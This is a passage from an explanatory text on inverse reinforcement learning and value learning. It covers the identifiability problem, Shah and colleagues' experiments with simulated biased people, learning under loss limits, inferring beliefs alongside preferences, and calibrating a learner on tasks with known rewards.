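Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. One of their arguments for this conjecture uses *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify how much of each price came from anchoring and how much came from liking chocolate.

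They also point out that people disagree about what is rational. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles and got conflicting answers about which choices were rational. Some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A sensible pair therefore contains information about whoever judges what is rational, as well as about the person who chose.

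These arguments suggest that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture also requires another pair to be simpler. If a real reward and a real planner cause the behaviour, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain both. The absurd pairs would then need that program plus the extra lines, so the sensible pair would be slightly simpler. This is possible, but a brain may not have one part that stores a reward and another that pursues it. Even if it does, simplicity would give little reason to prefer the true reward to its opposite.

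A broader objection is that the argument would apply equally to physics. Physicists successfully explain events by laws and starting conditions, even though "laws" that merely list everything that happens would fit the same events. But physicists can test laws by setting up new conditions, while an observer who already knows what a person would do under all conditions has no further test to run. The stakes also differ, because two rewards that predict identical behaviour can lead a machine to do opposite things.

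In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the submitted version simply assumed the sensible pair to be complex, even for someone who already knew the behaviour, but found the authors' reply convincing. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

Evidence other than behaviour could help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. Her call fits both explanations, but an observer who could see the calculation behind it could tell them apart. With a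 real brain, the observer would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner. Asking Alice would also require an assumption, because her answer is itself behaviour and the observer would have to take it as sincere.

### A test with simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested how much a learner has to assume in practice. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a reward or a penalty, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. Five kinds of people had a bias: naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, like the two walkers tempted by doughnuts; myopic people; overconfident people, who underestimated the risk of slipping; and underconfident people, who overestimated it. A sixth kind planned perfectly. Each kind also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann rule, for 12 in all.

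The learner's planner was a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of exact planning. Every version assumed that a single planner explained behaviour in all 8,000 grids, and one version assumed nothing else. A second first trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the biased behaviour. A third was given the rewards in 7,000 grids, learned the planner from those grids, and inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. For comparison, Shah and colleagues also trained networks to imitate perfect or Boltzmann choosers and left them unchanged.

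They scored each inferred reward by having a perfect planner pursue it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the planner earned. They also checked how often each learner predicted a person's next action after the walls moved. The table averages their results over the different kinds of people.

| What the learner assumed | Reward earned, people without noise | Reward earned, noisy people | Reward earned, all 12 kinds | Actions predicted |
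|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared planner and nothing else | 3% | 3% | 2.6% | 69% |
| Perfect choice | 87% | 47% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% | 79.7% | 59% |
| Near-perfect choice as a starting point | 87% | 86% | 86.4% | 61% |
| Known rewards in 7,000 grids | 87% | 92% | 89.5% | 60% |
| Near-perfect choice, with exact planning instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 71.9% | 24% |

With no further assumption, the inferred reward was nearly useless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It scored 2.6% for each of the 12 kinds of people. This suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on which kind of person the learner was watching, and that the network accounted for the behaviour by itself, much as in the pure-habit explanation of the cake-eater.

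Starting from a near-perfect planner earned about 7 points more than assuming Boltzmann choice, and knowing some rewards earned about 10 points more. The largest gains came from knowing some rewards when the human was a noisy hyperbolic discounter. Assuming Boltzmann choice earned 77% for naive discounters and 75% for sophisticated ones, while knowing some rewards earned about 99% for both. Starting from a near-perfect planner hardly helped with either.

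The network's errors offset these gains. When the people were perfect planners, exact planning earned 98.1%, but the learner that knew some rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss dwarfs the benefit of learning the biases. That seems too strong, since the loss of 11 points isn't much larger than the gains of 7 and 10. Exact planning was also fragile, earning less than 9% when the perfect planners became noisy.

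The experiment doesn't compare learning the biases with using the exact Boltzmann formula, which is the comparison that matters most for the minimal model. In his interview with Filan, Shah explained that the Boltzmann learner was also a network, trained on simulated Boltzmann choosers, and that the exact formula would have done better. The results therefore don't show that learning the biases beats the Boltzmann model that engineers would actually use.

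The task was also forgiving. Shah said that a learner mostly needed to find the square with the highest reward, and many of the biased people still went there. Without noise, assuming that people choose perfectly worked as well as learning their biases. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people like the cake-eater, who usually choose the worse option.

Starting from a near-perfect planner is a loose version of the ranking condition. How strongly it constrains the learner depends on how long training lasts and how large its steps are. Filan suggested instead penalising the planner for moving away from the optimal one, and Shah agreed that this would be easier to control.

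### Good predictions, wrong values

The learner that assumed least predicted people's actions best and earned the least reward. Exact planning predicted them worst, yet earned the most from people without noise. (Several moves in a grid are often equally good, which lowers all the prediction scores.)

Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which the model that better predicts a person's behaviour is wrong about their preferences. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if it gets the person's plan wrong on two days, it is right only 98% of the time. A learner that picks the more accurate model would keep giving the person boring work even after a shortcut to the goal appeared.

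Steinhardt and Evans doubt that the model with the right explanation will eventually predict behaviour best, even though it can predict finer details. They point to language modelling, where for years models that used only the preceding words predicted the next word better than models that included grammar. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to reward, such as what the person would do if a short cut appeared.

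They also simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. The learner knows how unpleasant the work is and has to infer how much she values finishing. If it assumes that she is rational apart from random noise, after six days it is very confident that finishing isn't worth the work to her. When she does the task, its estimate returns almost to where it began, because it now attributes all her behaviour to noise. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care, but the right kind of bias was among its options from the start.

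### Limiting the size of the mistakes

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a rule for choice probabilities. Each person comes with a stated limit ε on how much reward their behaviour loses. The learner keeps every reward $r$ that respects the limit:

$$\max_{d'}\; r \cdot d' \;-\; r \cdot d \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

Here $d$ records how often the person takes each action in each situation, and $d'$ ranges over everything they could have done. With several people, the learner keeps only the *feasible* rewards, those that satisfy every person's limit. The rewards can't be negative and must add up to one, which fixes their scale.

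Suppose that on this scale, fruit is worth 0.6 to the cake-eater and cake 0.4. He takes cake 70% of the time, so he loses 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 on average. If the limit on this loss is 0.14, the feasible rewards range from fruit being better by 0.2 to cake being better by 0.47. The learner can't determine which dessert he prefers, but unlike the Boltzmann learner, it hasn't ruled out that he prefers fruit.

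A second person's behaviour can largely settle which food is better. Suppose a colleague with the same tastes takes fruit 95% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. The rewards consistent with both people's limits range from fruit being better by 0.2 to cake being better by 0.01, so the learner can be nearly sure that fruit is at least as good.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding people to the data never enlarges the feasible set. If the people are varied enough in the right ways, the set can shrink towards rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even when nobody in the data behaves near-optimally. They also construct cases in which this method's error becomes arbitrarily small, while methods based on maximum entropy or on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error.

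All of this depends on the limits being correct. Swapping the two limits in the example would make the feasible rewards range from cake being better by 0.03 to fruit being better by 0.01, which excludes the true reward. Nobody can measure these losses without knowing the reward, the same difficulty that weakened the maximum-entropy argument. An upper limit is easier to defend than an exact average, but the learner can infer little from a high one. For the cake-eater alone, a limit of 0.7 would allow every possible reward.

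### Inferring beliefs as well

Some apparent mistakes come from false beliefs, as when the diner didn't know the soup was oversalted, so a learner could try to infer beliefs along with preferences.

Rawat and Rust survey methods for inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour. These methods assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and that choices look random because the observer can't see everything the person sees. Economists use them to predict how people would respond to untried policies. One study estimated what Danish drivers want from cars while taxes on new cars were very high. It concluded that lowering those taxes and raising the tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, bring in more revenue and reduce emissions.

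Behaviour often determines only a combination of preference and belief. Suppose soup is worth 2 to a diner and salad 0, β is 1, and he can have curry now or wait for whichever of the other two is left. If he waits half the time, curry must be worth as much to him as waiting. That means curry is worth 1 if he thinks the chance of soup is 50%, or 1.5 if he thinks it is 75%. A choice without uncertainty can separate his preference from his belief. If he takes soup over curry 62% of the time when he can definitely have either, curry is worth about 1.5, so he must put the chance of soup at about 75%.

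The assumption that people choose well given their beliefs fails for the cake-eater. A learner could explain his choices by supposing that he thinks fruit does him only 38% as much good as it really does. It would then serve him fruit, the right dessert, for the wrong reason. More accurate information about his beliefs would make the inference worse. If the learner asked him and found that he knows the facts, it would have to infer that he cares little about his health, and would serve him cake.

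### Calibrating on known rewards

Another approach is to measure people's biases on tasks where the observer already knows the reward, as one version of Shah and colleagues' learner did. To make the reward known, Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. Someone may not value $2,000 twice as much as $1,000, but two tickets double the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who values a chance in proportion to its size. The gambles in which most people chose the worse option are a reason to doubt that people always value chances this way.

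Calibration replaces the ranking condition with the assumption that a person has the same biases in both kinds of task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases for different tasks.

The cake-eater example shows roughly how much error calibration can tolerate. If he is as impatient about lottery tickets as he is about dessert, an experiment with tickets would reveal the 38.4% weight he gives to later rewards, and the learner could correct for it. If he is more patient about tickets and the experiment gives a weight of 80%, the learner will infer that fruit is worth 1.44, less than cake's 2, and wrongly serve him cake. The learner will serve the right dessert as long as the measured weight is below about 58%.
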